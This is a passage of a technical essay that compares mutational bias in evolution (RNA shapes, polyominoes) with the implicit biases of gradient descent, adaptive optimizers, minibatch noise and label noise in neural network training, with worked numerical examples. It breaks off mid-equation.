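Selection can act on a phenotype only after some mutation has produced it, and mutations produce some phenotypes far more often than others. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied how long a population takes to find each one. They added a genotype–phenotype map, a rule that assigns a phenotype to every genotype, to a Wright–Fisher model in which each individual has a single copy of its genome. If the genome has L letters, each of which mutates with probability μ, a population of N produces about NLμ mutations per generation. Let φ be the fraction of these that yield a given new phenotype. When the population is diverse, the median time until the phenotype first appears is

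T = ln 2 / (N·L·μ·φ).

With 120 mutations per generation, a phenotype produced by one in 1,000 mutations typically appears within 6 generations, while one produced by one in 100,000 takes about 580. In a genetically uniform population, the waiting time depends less on the population size N, because all copies of a genotype can mutate to the same set of neighbouring genotypes. The waiting time is still proportional to 1/φ, where φ is the fraction of mutations that produce the phenotype, for phenotypes that are not within one mutation of most genotypes.

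Schaper and Louis first checked the formula on an artificial map that scattered 58 phenotypes at random over 16.8 million genotypes. On this map, a phenotype's φ almost exactly equalled its share of all genotypes. They then used RNA of length 20, where 1.1 trillion sequences fold into 11,219 shapes. In a population that started from one of the most common shapes, the most frequent alternatives appeared in about 1,000 generations. After 2 billion generations, over 42% of the shapes within one mutation of the starting network had not appeared, and the estimated time to find them all was over 10 trillion generations. The formula fitted less well than on the artificial map because similar RNA sequences have similar neighbours, so a population must move further to find new shapes. Some common shapes were also impossible to reach directly from the starting shape.

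Another simulation tested whether a shape that arises more often can prevail over a fitter one. A population of 1,000 RNA molecules of length 12 started with one shape, and two other shapes were fitter. Mutations produced the first of these 6.7% of the time and the second only 0.15% of the time. The second shape was the fitter of the two in most runs, yet the first was much more likely to reach fixation, even when its advantage was far smaller. If mutations are rare, the chance that a shape takes over first depends on how often it arises multiplied by its chance of fixation. The second shape would therefore need roughly 45 times the advantage to be as likely as the first to take over. It can need even more, because a population that stays at one genotype for a long time keeps producing the same common mutants, giving them repeated chances at fixation.

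Under this bias, the fitter phenotype loses because it never appears or appears too late, whereas survival of the flattest acts among genotypes that are already present. More mutations weaken the effect. When Schaper and Louis raised the mutation rate, the population reached the rarer shape more often. In a large enough population, both shapes would appear early and selection could favor the fitter one. For longer RNA, however, the differences in frequency are too large for any realistic population to offset. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* puts the difference between the most common and rarest shapes at 10 orders of magnitude for length 20 and estimates it at more than 50 for length 100.

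### Symmetry and simplicity without selection for either

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that the frequent phenotypes tend to be simple. A genome that builds a symmetric shape can use the same part several times, so fewer of its letters have to be exactly right. The rest can vary freely, so many genotypes produce the same shape.

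The argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with M keys. The chance that it types a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. If a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the 21 characters that mean "print 01 500 times" produce one such string with probability 1/M²¹. Outputs with short descriptions are therefore enormously more likely. For many maps from inputs to outputs, the probability P of an output obeys

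P ≤ 2^(−aK − b),

where K is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants for the map. In the polyomino map described below, Johnston and colleagues illustrate the limit with a = 0.75, so ten extra units of complexity lower the highest possible probability about 180-fold. The formula sets only an upper limit, and a simple output can still be rare.

They tested the idea on polyominoes, flat shapes made of square tiles. Each genome encoded up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges stick together. Fitness depended only on how close the finished shape came to 16 tiles, so all 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes were equally fit. Seventeen of them have the full rotational symmetry of a square. If every shape were equally likely, one of these would appear about once in 770,000 runs, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that reached fixation. The frequencies in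 the evolved populations closely followed those in 100 million random genomes, because the map from genomes to shapes determined which 16-tile shapes were likely.

Natural molecules have a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 protein complexes, which are groups of protein molecules bound together. Among complexes with six units, the common arrangements were much more symmetric than the possible arrangements as a whole. For RNA of length 30, a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603 of about 3 million possible shapes, and the frequencies of these shapes correlated at 0.71 with their frequencies in random sequences. At length 100, where the researchers had to group the shapes into 16 broad classes, the correlation was 0.92.

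The polyomino result is the least ambiguous, because the simulation rules out any advantage for symmetry. In nature, symmetric protein complexes may also be more stable or easier for cells to control, and selection could have favoured them for those reasons. Johnston and colleagues consider biased variation the main explanation, but they concede that the close numerical match between proteins and such a simple tile model is probably partly luck. The RNA evidence is stronger than the protein evidence, since researchers can calculate how sequences fold, but a correlation of 0.71 still leaves about half of the variation in frequency unexplained. Some of that remainder is sampling error, and some may be due to selection.

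### Where selection overrides the bias

Most of this evidence comes from molecules and computer models in which a mutation either changes a discrete shape or leaves it alone. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* finds that phenotypes occur at unequal frequencies in RNA, polyominoes and simplified proteins, even when one genotype can produce several phenotypes. Johnston and colleagues also sampled the 156 parameters of a model of cell division in yeast. The behaviour that one key protein complex shows in nature was the simplest they found and the most likely to arise at random. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the bias in biomorphs, branching figures that a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins draws from a few numerical "genes". These models make it plausible that the bias also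 acts on the development of whole organisms, but they don't measure it in real ones.

Johnston and colleagues expect the argument to be weaker for traits that many genes affect, such as human height. The population already contains thousands of variants that slightly raise or lower height, so selection can change it by altering their frequencies, and no rare mutation is required. Bias in which forms arise matters most over long periods, when evolution depends on new forms. It also matters more when many forms would be about equally good, as with the 16-tile polyominoes, than when one form has a large advantage and arises often enough for selection to spread it.

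The lottery of neutral evolution described in the previous section can therefore have very uneven odds. Chance decides what happens in each population, but ten populations might all evolve symmetric shapes without any selection for symmetry. Networks trained by gradient descent may have comparable biases. SGD tends to favour solutions with low sharpness, which resemble robust genotypes in that small changes do little harm. Johnston and colleagues also cite evidence that random weights tend to produce simple functions and that SGD finds those functions with similar probabilities. Since evolution can also have an implicit bias, the difference between it and training has to lie in how strong their biases are and what produces them.

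## What gradient descent chooses when there is no noise

When training uses all of the data at every step, only the starting weights are random. Such runs therefore show how much of the starting point remains after training, and which solutions the optimizer tends to reach regardless of where it starts. Mathematicians can answer both questions exactly for some linear models, but for deep networks they have answers only under restrictive assumptions.

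### The gradient along unconstrained directions

Some weights don't affect any training output. In scans of handwritten digits, a corner pixel may be black (zero) in every training image, so the weight that multiplies it contributes nothing. The slope of the loss in that weight is zero everywhere, not only where the loss is lowest, so gradient descent never changes the weight. Changing several weights together can also leave every training output the same. In example A, this happens whenever the weights move parallel to the line of solutions, even far from the line.

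Other unconstrained directions come from symmetries of the network. In example B, doubling w1 and halving w2 leaves the output unchanged for every input. The same is true of doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next when the units between them are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. The slope along such a direction is again zero everywhere, but the direction depends on the current values of the weights.

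The remaining unconstrained directions are flat only on the minimum-loss manifold itself. Suppose the loss is (1 + w1²)·w2². It is zero wherever w2 is zero, so the w1 axis is the floor of a trough whose sides get steeper with distance from w1 = 0. At the point (1, 1), the slope is 4 in w2 and 2 in w1, so gradient descent moves along the trough as well as down its side. With very small steps, it reaches the floor at about (0.75, 0) and stops there because the gradient is zero. Without noise, all movement along such a direction therefore happens while the loss is still falling.

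### Why linear regression keeps part of its starting point

Linear regression is example A with any number of weights and examples. For a single example with squared error,

gradient = 2 × (output − target) × input,

where the input is a list with one number per weight. Each example can therefore push the weights only forwards or backwards along its own input, and a step based on many examples is a sum of such pushes. Mathematicians call the set of all these sums the span of the inputs. Whatever part of the starting weights lies at right angles to the span never moves.

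If training reaches zero loss, this determines where it ends. If two solutions were reachable from the same start, their difference would lie in the span of the training inputs. It would also be at right angles to that span, because both solutions give the same output for every training input. Only a difference of zero meets both conditions, so there is just one reachable solution. It is also the solution nearest to the start. Any other solution differs from it by a vector at right angles to the span, and so is farther from the start by Pythagoras's theorem. When the start is zero, the nearest solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

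Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that neither the step size nor the use of minibatches changes this endpoint. Minibatch updates use fewer examples but still lie in the same span.

In example A, the input is (1, 2) and the target is 5. A run that starts with weights (0, 0) has an initial output of 0 and a gradient of (−10, −20). A step size of 0.05 moves the weights to (0.5, 1), which halves the error. The next step reaches (0.75, 1.5), and the run converges to (1, 2). A run that starts from (2, −1) also has an initial output of 0, so it takes identical steps and converges to (3, 1). The quantity 2·w1 − w2 stays at 0 throughout the first run and at 5 throughout the second. Given the new input (2, 1), the first trained model outputs 4 and the second outputs 7.

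If both starting weights come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the outputs for that new input average 4 across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Making the starting weights a hundred times smaller reduces that standard deviation to 0.013. With a million weights and 1,000 examples, a linear model has at least 999,000 frozen dimensions. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, 2017) calls them a frozen subspace and finds that low error on new data requires small starting weights. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports that the test error of ordinary gradient descent grows with the size of the starting weights. Weight decay can remove the frozen part of the weights, which the gradient of the loss leaves unchanged.

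Part of the argument carries over to deep networks. In a fully connected first layer, the gradient for each unit's weights is again a sum of multiples of the training inputs, whatever the later layers compute. Any part of those weights at right angles to all the inputs therefore keeps its random initial value. The proof does not cover later layers, because their inputs change during training.

Replicate runs therefore end in different places, as replicate populations do under genetic drift. But drift makes a new random draw every generation, while in linear regression the only draw that affects where a run ends is the choice of starting weights. Further steps don't add to the spread between runs, even with minibatches, and no solution ever replaces the others.

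### The same data and start, but different optimizers

The nearest solution wins only if the optimizer steps along the gradient. Suppose instead that each step uses only the sign of each slope and changes both weights by the same amount. From (0, 0) in example A, w1 and w2 then rise together until w1 + 2·w2 = 5, which happens at (5/3, 5/3). Another rule, called coordinate descent, changes only the weight with the steepest slope. In example A that is always w2, so w1 stays at zero. If the steps shrink enough to avoid overshooting, the three rules give these results:

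| Rule for each step | Endpoint from (0, 0) | What is smallest among all solutions | Output for inputs 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the gradient | (1, 2) | sum of squared weights | 4 |
| Follow the sign of each slope | (5/3, 5/3) | largest weight, ignoring signs | 5 |
| Change only the steepest weight | (0, 5/2) | sum of the weights, ignoring signs | 2.5 |

Chance causes none of the differences in the last column. The endpoint still depends on the starting point, but in a different way for each rule. Sign steps in this example preserve w1 − w2 instead of 2·w1 − w2, so from (2, −1) they end at (11/3, 2/3).

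Some common optimizers behave like the sign rule in some cases. AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam are called adaptive because they divide each weight's slope by a measure of how large its slopes have been. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) proves that all three, starting from zero, reach the solution whose weights are equal in size and can differ only in sign, provided that such a solution exists and has a particular form. Example A has one, (5/3, 5/3).

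The pattern in the table does not hold for larger problems. Gunasekar and colleagues gave a case with three weights and two examples in which the optimizer measures step length by a norm (a measure of the size of a list of numbers) between those of coordinate descent and gradient descent. The endpoint depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it was not the solution nearest to the start in that norm. They proved a general rule for mirror descent, a family of methods that apply the gradient step to a transformed version of the weights. If the transformation is the logarithm, each step multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. The logarithms then move only within the span of the inputs, and the endpoint minimizes a measure of distance from the start that is determined by the transformation. From (1, 1) in example A, this method ends at about (1.35, 1.82), while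 gradient descent ends at (1.4, 1.8).

Neither kind of preference is reliably better for new data. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) analyses an artificial dataset on which the minimum-norm solution classifies every new example correctly. *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) presents a dataset on which the minimum-norm solution does badly. In one setting, gradient descent reached the minimum-norm solution to within rounding error and was right 63% of the time. Adam stopped close to that solution and was right 91% of the time, while a variant of AdaGrad ended much farther away and made no errors.

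### What stays constant when weights multiply

Example B has no frozen direction, but part of the start survives there too. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product w1·w2. With infinitely small steps, an idealization known as gradient flow, w1 changes at the rate −g·w2 and w2 at the rate −g·w1. The rate of change of w1² − w2² is then

2·w1·(−g·w2) − 2·w2·(−g·w1) = 0.

The imbalance w1² − w2² therefore keeps its starting value, which, together with the condition w1·w2 = 1, determines the endpoint up to a choice of branch. A run that starts at (2, 0) has an imbalance of 4 and ends at about (2.06, 0.49). A run that starts at (0.1, −0.02) has almost no imbalance and ends within 0.3% of (1, 1). Starting from the mirror image, (−0.1, 0.02), leads equally close to (−1, −1). When the starting weights are small, the seed hardly affects the balance between the layers, but it still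 determines which branch training reaches.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove the corresponding result for deep networks, including fully connected and convolutional ones with ReLU units. Under gradient flow, the difference between the sums of squared weights in any two layers stays constant, so if all the weights start small, the layers end up nearly balanced, even though the loss has no term favoring balance.

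In practice, gradient descent takes steps of finite size. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a step of size η multiplies the imbalance in example B by exactly 1 − η²g². With η = 0.01 and g = 2, the imbalance shrinks by 0.04% per step. As training without noise approaches the minimum, g goes to zero and the shrinking stops, but minibatch noise can keep it going.

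### Small starting weights and sparse solutions

Multiplying weights together can also change which function training finds. Suppose each weight in example A is the square of another, so that w1 = u1² and w2 = u2², and gradient descent adjusts u1 and u2. The model can still represent every solution with no negative weights. The slope for u1 is now proportional to u1, and the slope for u2 to u2, so each grows in proportion to its current size. Because the second input is twice the first, w2's growth rate is twice that of w1.

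If u1 and u2 both start at 1, very small steps lead to w1 = 1.35 and w2 = 1.82, the same endpoint as mirror descent with logarithms. If they both start at 0.1, the result is about (0.16, 2.42), and if they start at 0.01, it is about (0.016, 2.49). From a tiny start, the weights must grow by a large factor, and w1 is still close to zero when w2 is big enough to fit the data. As the starting value approaches zero, the result approaches (0, 2.5), a sparse solution, one in which many of the weights are zero.

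The size of the starting weights, which a programmer chooses, can matter more than their particular random values. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the connection between gradient descent and mirror descent to models in which each weight is a product over any number of layers. Finite steps add a disturbance to mirror descent, and the proof bounds its size by a quantity that falls with the square of the step size.

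When the weights form matrices, the counterpart of sparsity is low rank. A low-rank matrix has few independent rows, so a small number of patterns describes it. Gradient descent on a product of two matrices often finds low-rank solutions. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, with squared error, gradient descent on such a product reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be small for low-rank matrices. The conjecture assumes a start infinitely close to zero and infinitely small steps, and the first proof added a condition on the data. Practice can only approximate these assumptions. Training can't start at exactly zero, because the gradient vanishes there and the weights would never change.

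### The maximum margin in classification

Networks that sort inputs into classes usually train on a loss with no minimum. Suppose each example is labeled +1 or −1, and a linear model uses the sign of its output as the predicted label. Let m be the output times the true label, so that m is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. If the model classifies every example correctly, doubling all its weights lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit during training. Their direction matters because it determines the boundary between the classes.

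Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m). An example with m = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with m = 20, so late in training only the examples closest to the boundary still have much influence. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this preference is useful because theorems limit the error that a classifier with a large margin can make on new data.

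In contrast to regression, the limit is the same for every start. The frozen part of the starting weights is still there, but the rest outgrows it. After t steps the weights are approximately

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and, for almost all datasets, the remainder stays bounded. A logarithm grows very slowly. If ŵ has length 1 and the frozen part also has length 1, the weights are still about 4 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction after a million steps, and about 2 degrees away after a trillion. Real training stops long before the seed's influence is gone.

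Because the approach is slow, long training can keep reducing errors on held-out data even while the loss on that data rises. Soudry and colleagues show this with a convolutional network trained to classify small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the share misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Growing weights increase the loss from each remaining mistake even as the boundary improves. The theorem does not cover a network like this when all its layers train together, so the experiment shows only that the behaviour is similar.

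Other optimizers maximize other margins. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers with an exponential loss, stepping in the steepest direction under any norm leads to the largest margin measured in that norm, from any starting point and with any small enough step size. Their results for squared error are much less general. AdaGrad is an exception because it divides each slope by a running total of all the past ones. The slopes fade so fast that this total stays finite, so the first few steps permanently affect the scaling. *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment that trained a network with three weights from 100 random starts. The final scaling that AdaGrad applied to the weights differed from run to run, while the scalings of RMSProp and a version of Adam without momentum (the running average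 of recent gradients that it normally steps along) agreed across all 100, so how much the seed matters can depend on the optimizer.

### Adam, Muon and minibatches

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends these results to two optimizers used to train large language models. Muon, the newer of the two, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the step so that it is equally large in every direction in which the averaged gradient acts. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. For smooth homogeneous networks, gradient descent with momentum favours a large margin relative to the sum of squared weights, Adam relative to the largest single weight, and Muon relative to the spectral norm, the most that any layer's matrix can stretch an input.

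The proofs assume that the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule and that the direction of the weights settles down. They also leave out a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Earlier work that kept the constant found the same preference as for gradient descent, because the constant dominates once the slopes become tiny. Gronich and Vardi argue that in practice the constant is negligible throughout training. They tested the theory by training two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 images, with ten seeds per optimizer. As predicted, gradient descent achieved the largest margin by the first measure and Muon by the third, while Adam and a related sign-based method did best by the second. Networks trained from different seeds may still differ even if their margins are similar, because the theorems guarantee only a direction that meets the first-order conditions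 for a maximum, and a nonlinear network may have many such directions.

Minibatches matter more for these optimizers than for plain gradient descent. Ordinary SGD still reaches the maximum margin on linear classifiers if its steps are small enough. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) prove that sign steps based on one example at a time can fail completely. Their counterexample has two examples from different classes, with inputs such as (1, −0.5) and (0.5, −1). Both inputs have signs (+, −), so the two examples push the weights in opposite directions along the same line. Every point on that line puts both examples in the same class or leaves them tied, so training never gets both right.

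Momentum removes much of this effect by averaging over successive minibatches, and the result approaches the maximum-margin solution as the average covers more steps. The theorem that guarantees this is very conservative. In one experiment, with 200 examples, batches of 20 and a momentum setting of 0.99, training came close to the maximum-margin solution even though the theorem's condition was far from met. Variance reduction, which corrects each minibatch gradient using an occasionally computed gradient over all the data, recovers the maximum-margin solution exactly in theory, though more slowly.

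Li, Tang and Zou also constructed a dataset on which sign steps with a batch size of one do succeed but reach a different solution. The final direction depended on how many examples each class had, not on how close any of them were to the boundary, and reshuffling the data did not change it. Using minibatches can therefore replace one systematic bias with another without making the outcome random.

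### Where the theory stops

No known norm describes the bias of deep nonlinear networks in general. One difficulty is that the same bias toward small weights can favour different functions in models that are built differently. In the squared version of example A, the sparse solution (0, 2.5) has the smallest sum u1² + u2², because that sum equals w1 + w2. In the original version, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squared weights. Researchers have worked out which functions this bias favours only for special cases such as deep linear networks. Soudry and colleagues add that a nonlinear network can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions with equally small weights, and they expect gradient descent to have further biases that select among them.

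The proofs for Adam and Muon cover ordinary ReLU networks only if the slopes of the network's outputs, suitably scaled, converge during training. Gronich and Vardi's ReLU experiments appear to violate that condition, although the margins still followed the predicted pattern. There are results for gradient descent on some non-homogeneous networks, but the bias of Adam and Muon on such networks remains an open question. The maximum-margin theorems describe the limit of endless training on data that the network can classify perfectly. Language models do not meet that condition because they cannot predict every next word.

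## How minibatch noise pushes weights in a consistent direction

In many networks, minibatch noise moves the weights in a direction that is the same in every run, even though the noise averages to zero at every step. It also scatters the weights, as genetic drift scatters allele frequencies.

### Where minibatch noise can act

If every per-example gradient is zero along some direction, minibatch noise is also zero along it. Suppose that the desired output in example A is 5 plus label noise, a fresh random error with a variance of 1 at every step. The gradient is still always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so label noise changes how far each step goes but not the line it moves along. With a step size of 0.05, the output for the training input keeps fluctuating around 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while 2·w1 − w2 keeps its starting value. Genetic drift differs because chance in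 who leaves offspring acts directly on neutral alleles.

The noise also depends on where the weights are. With squared error, each per-example gradient is proportional to the network's error on that example, multiplied by how sensitive the output is to each weight, so a network that fits every example exactly has no minibatch noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives the noise for networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. One part comes from what the network has yet to learn and another from label noise. Along any one pattern in the data, the first part peaks before the network has fully learned the pattern and then fades to zero, after which only label noise keeps the weights moving.

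Label noise can occur even in data without mistakes. For example, the next word of a text is partly unpredictable, so a language model's per-example gradients still differ when its average loss is as low as it can go.

### How noise balances two weights

At a solution of example B, a data point with a label error pushes the weights along (w2, w1). This direction is at right angles to the curve w1·w2 = 1, so the noise has no component along the curve there. But the direction of the push depends on the weights, so two opposite pushes in a row do not quite cancel.

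SGD might start at (w1, w2) = (2, 1/2) with a step size of 0.01 and draw two successive examples whose slopes with respect to the product w1·w2 are −2 and +2. The first step adds 0.02 times w2 to w1 and 0.02 times w1 to w2, which gives (2.01, 0.54). The second step subtracts 0.02 times the other weight's new value from each weight, which gives (1.9992, 0.4998). Both weights are now 0.04% smaller than at the start. Their product is slightly too small, and later steps restore it by adding to each weight in proportion to the other, so most of the correction goes to w2. This leaves the weights at about (1.9993, 0.5002), so the gap between them has narrowed.

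For any sequence of examples, each step multiplies the imbalance w1² − w2² by 1 − η²g², as it does without noise, but g is now the slope of the current minibatch's loss with respect to the product w1w2. Because g is squared, a minibatch that pushes the product up reduces the imbalance as much as one that pushes it down equally hard, so the imbalance shrinks systematically even though g is random.

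In the version of example B that Arditi and colleagues study, the inputs and the label noise both have variance 1. On the curve, g is −2 times the label error times the input, and g² averages 4. With η = 0.01 and one example per step, the imbalance shrinks by 0.04% per step on average and halves in about 1,700 steps. A run that starts at (2, 1/2) comes within 1% of (1, 1) after roughly 11,000 steps. In four simulated runs with these settings, the weights moved quickly to the curve and then slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Averaging over a batch of B examples makes the motion along the curve B times slower, and halving the step size makes it four times slower. Without label noise, the weights stop moving once they reach the curve.

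Runs with different seeds therefore end at the same point, apart from the choice of branch. This is nearly the opposite of genetic drift, in which initially identical populations diverge.

### The entropic loss

Example B has an exact formula, but most networks do not. A more general method compares SGD with gradient flow, whose path bends as the slope changes, whereas each SGD step is straight. The method finds a modified loss for which gradient flow matches the real steps more closely. For full-batch gradient descent, this modified loss is, to leading order, the original loss plus η/4 times the squared length of its gradient.

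Liu Ziyin and colleagues applied this correction to each minibatch separately, averaged the results and called the sum the entropic loss:

entropic loss = training loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the minibatch gradient.

The average in the second, entropic term has two parts. One is the squared length of the full gradient, which is zero everywhere on a minimum-loss manifold. The other is the variance of the per-example gradients divided by B. Among solutions of equal loss, the entropic loss is therefore lowest where the minibatch noise is weakest.

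In example B, the squared length of the per-example gradient averages 4(w1² + w2²), which is 8 at (1, 1), 17 at (2, 1/2) and 400 at (10, 1/10). Moving down the slope of the entropic term reduces the imbalance by a fraction 4η² per step, or 0.04% for η = 0.01, which matches the exact formula.

*SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (Roberts, 2018) had reached a similar result by comparing two steps on separate halves of a batch with two steps on the whole batch. Averaged over possible datasets, the half-batch steps included an extra push towards weights where the per-example gradients vary less. This push exists only because the amount of noise depends on the weights. Many earlier analyses had assumed that the noise was the same everywhere, so in them it produced only a random walk with no consistent direction. Roberts left out his experimental results, but later work has tested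 the idea in detail.

### How label noise can change the function

All the solutions of example B compute the same function, so balancing the weights has no effect on the network's outputs. In other networks, label noise can change the predictions for new inputs. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with squared error and fresh label noise at every step. They proved that a solution with zero training error attracts SGD if and only if it is a local minimum, among such solutions, of

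the average over training examples of ‖slope of the output with respect to the weights‖².

The theorem assumes that the output varies smoothly with the weights, but it holds for networks of any width or depth. In example A, the slope of the output is just the input (1, 2), so the sum of the squared slopes is 5 everywhere and label noise has no effect on which solution training reaches. But in the version of example A where w1 = u1² and w2 = u2², the slopes are 2·u1 and 4·u2, and their squares add up to 4·w1 + 16·w2. Along the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5, this sum is 20 at (5, 0) and 40 at (0, 2.5), so with small steps, label noise moves the weights towards (5, 0). Gradient descent without noise, from tiny starting weights, approaches (0, 2.5) instead. For the new inputs 2 and 1, the solution (5, 0) gives 10 and (0, 2.5) gives 2.5.

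Blanc and colleagues tested the effect on larger problems. In one, SGD had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, starting far from the small weights that usually lead to low-rank solutions. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed high without label noise, but with it also fell to zero, though much more slowly than the training error. In another test, two-layer ReLU networks were trained to fit a curve through 12 points. Five runs without label noise gave different, needlessly complicated curves through the points, while ten runs with label noise gave simple curves that tended to connect the points with straight lines.

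These results do not show that all SGD has this bias. Without label noise, training in these experiments stopped soon after it reached zero error, and the outcome depended heavily on the starting weights. Adding label noise is equivalent to giving SGD two copies of each example with conflicting labels. Blanc and colleagues therefore suggest, without proving it, that ordinary data might have the same effect when the data are too hard to fit perfectly.

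*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) explains how noise that averages zero can produce steady motion by separating fast movement from slow movement. Noise pushes the weights up the sides of the trough, and the gradient pushes them back within about 1/η steps. Where the trough widens along its floor, the path back slants slightly towards the wider part, which moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to η² per step. Nothing pushes them back along the floor, so the movement adds up over about 1/η² steps.

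Blanc and colleagues' proof covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, where η is the step size, and the total movement over that many steps becomes negligible as η shrinks. With η = 0.001, and ignoring constant factors, that is 63,000 steps, whereas Li and colleagues' extended analysis covers a million. Li and colleagues also allow noise of any shape. Their equation has one term for systematic motion and one for a random walk along the floor. With label noise, the random walk disappears in the limit of small steps, and the systematic motion lowers the sharpness, measured as the sum of the curvatures over all the weights.

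They applied this to a linear model with d inputs, of which only k matter, and with each weight built from squares as in the example above. Starting from large weights, gradient descent without noise needs a number of examples proportional to d. With label noise, a number proportional to k·ln d is enough from any starting weights. If 10 inputs out of 10,000 matter, k·ln d is about 92. Noise can therefore remove an influence of the starting weights that would remain after noiseless training.

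### When noise switches off parts of a network

Noise can also act along the unconstrained direction, and its effect there need not be a plain random walk. Suppose a walker on a row of cells moves left or right with equal probability, but moves in one tick out of two on the left half of the row and only one tick out of eight on the right half. In the long run it spends four times as long in each cell on the right, because it leaves those cells less often. Walkers therefore gather where the noise is weak, although no single step favours that side. In the equation for random movement given at the start, this happens because D is inside both derivatives. If A is zero and nothing flows in or out at the ends, D·P must be constant in the long run, so P is highest where D is lowest.

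The argument depends on what determines the size of each step. Gas molecules at a uniform temperature move less freely inside a pile of rocks than outside it, yet the gas is no denser there. The argument applies to SGD because SGD computes each step from the weights before they move, as the walker in the example does from its position.

In the extreme case, the noise vanishes at certain values. In the Wright–Fisher model, it vanishes when an allele's frequency reaches 0 or 1, and for a weight, it vanishes at zero if the noise is proportional to the weight. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average over many runs never changes. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.75, so after 100 steps it has typically shrunk to less than a millionth of its starting value.

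Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found two common arrangements of weights that SGD can never leave. In one, all the weights into and out of a unit (a neuron) are zero. In the other, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights. Every example then gives both neurons the same gradient, so they stay identical. For a single weight near zero, the condition for collapse is

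curvature of the loss at zero + half the curvature of D at zero > 0.

The noise coefficient D grows with the step size divided by the batch size. If D is large enough, the sum can be positive even where the loss curves downwards, and noise can trap a weight at a local maximum of the loss. Because the condition is local, it implies that weights close to zero will probably stay close, but not that training will bring them there.

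Chen and colleagues looked for such neurons in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, several layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Larger step sizes generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size, which appears in the same ratio, had no such simple effect. They also varied how long they kept the step size high before lowering it. Longer periods led to fewer distinct neurons and better accuracy on test images, even though the training loss had stopped improving long before. This fits the theory, but a large step size also changes many other things, so the experiment does not establish that the loss of neurons caused the gain in accuracy.

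Stochastic collapse passes the third test for genetic drift better than any mechanism discussed so far. A neuron whose weights are all exactly zero cannot return under SGD, just as a lost allele cannot return without mutation or migration. The outcome is still less random than fixation, because either of two neutral alleles can take over, whereas stochastic collapse always moves towards the simpler network. Chance can affect which neurons disappear, because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training.

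### Learning to return the input unchanged

The full version of example B is the most detailed test of the entropic loss. Arditi and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs and 16 outputs to return their inputs unchanged. A network with all its learned corrections at zero already performs this task. When Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this design in 2016, they used the task to motivate it, hypothesizing that training could easily push the corrections to zero. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, SGD usually ended with nonzero corrections.

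In the first set of experiments, the label noise was equally strong in all 16 outputs. The entropic term is then lowest when the first layer rotates or reflects its input without stretching it and the second layer reverses this, but the term does not determine which rotation or reflection. All 16 runs, each lasting 2 million steps, ended close to such a solution.

With unequal noise, the first layer stretches some directions more than others. Consider a direction in which the label noise has variance λ. If the first layer stretches it by a factor a, the second must stretch it by 1/a. The gradient for the second layer is proportional to the signal it receives, which is proportional to a. The gradient for the first layer depends on errors that pass back through the second, which divides them by a. The relevant part of the average squared gradient is therefore

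a² + λ/a²,

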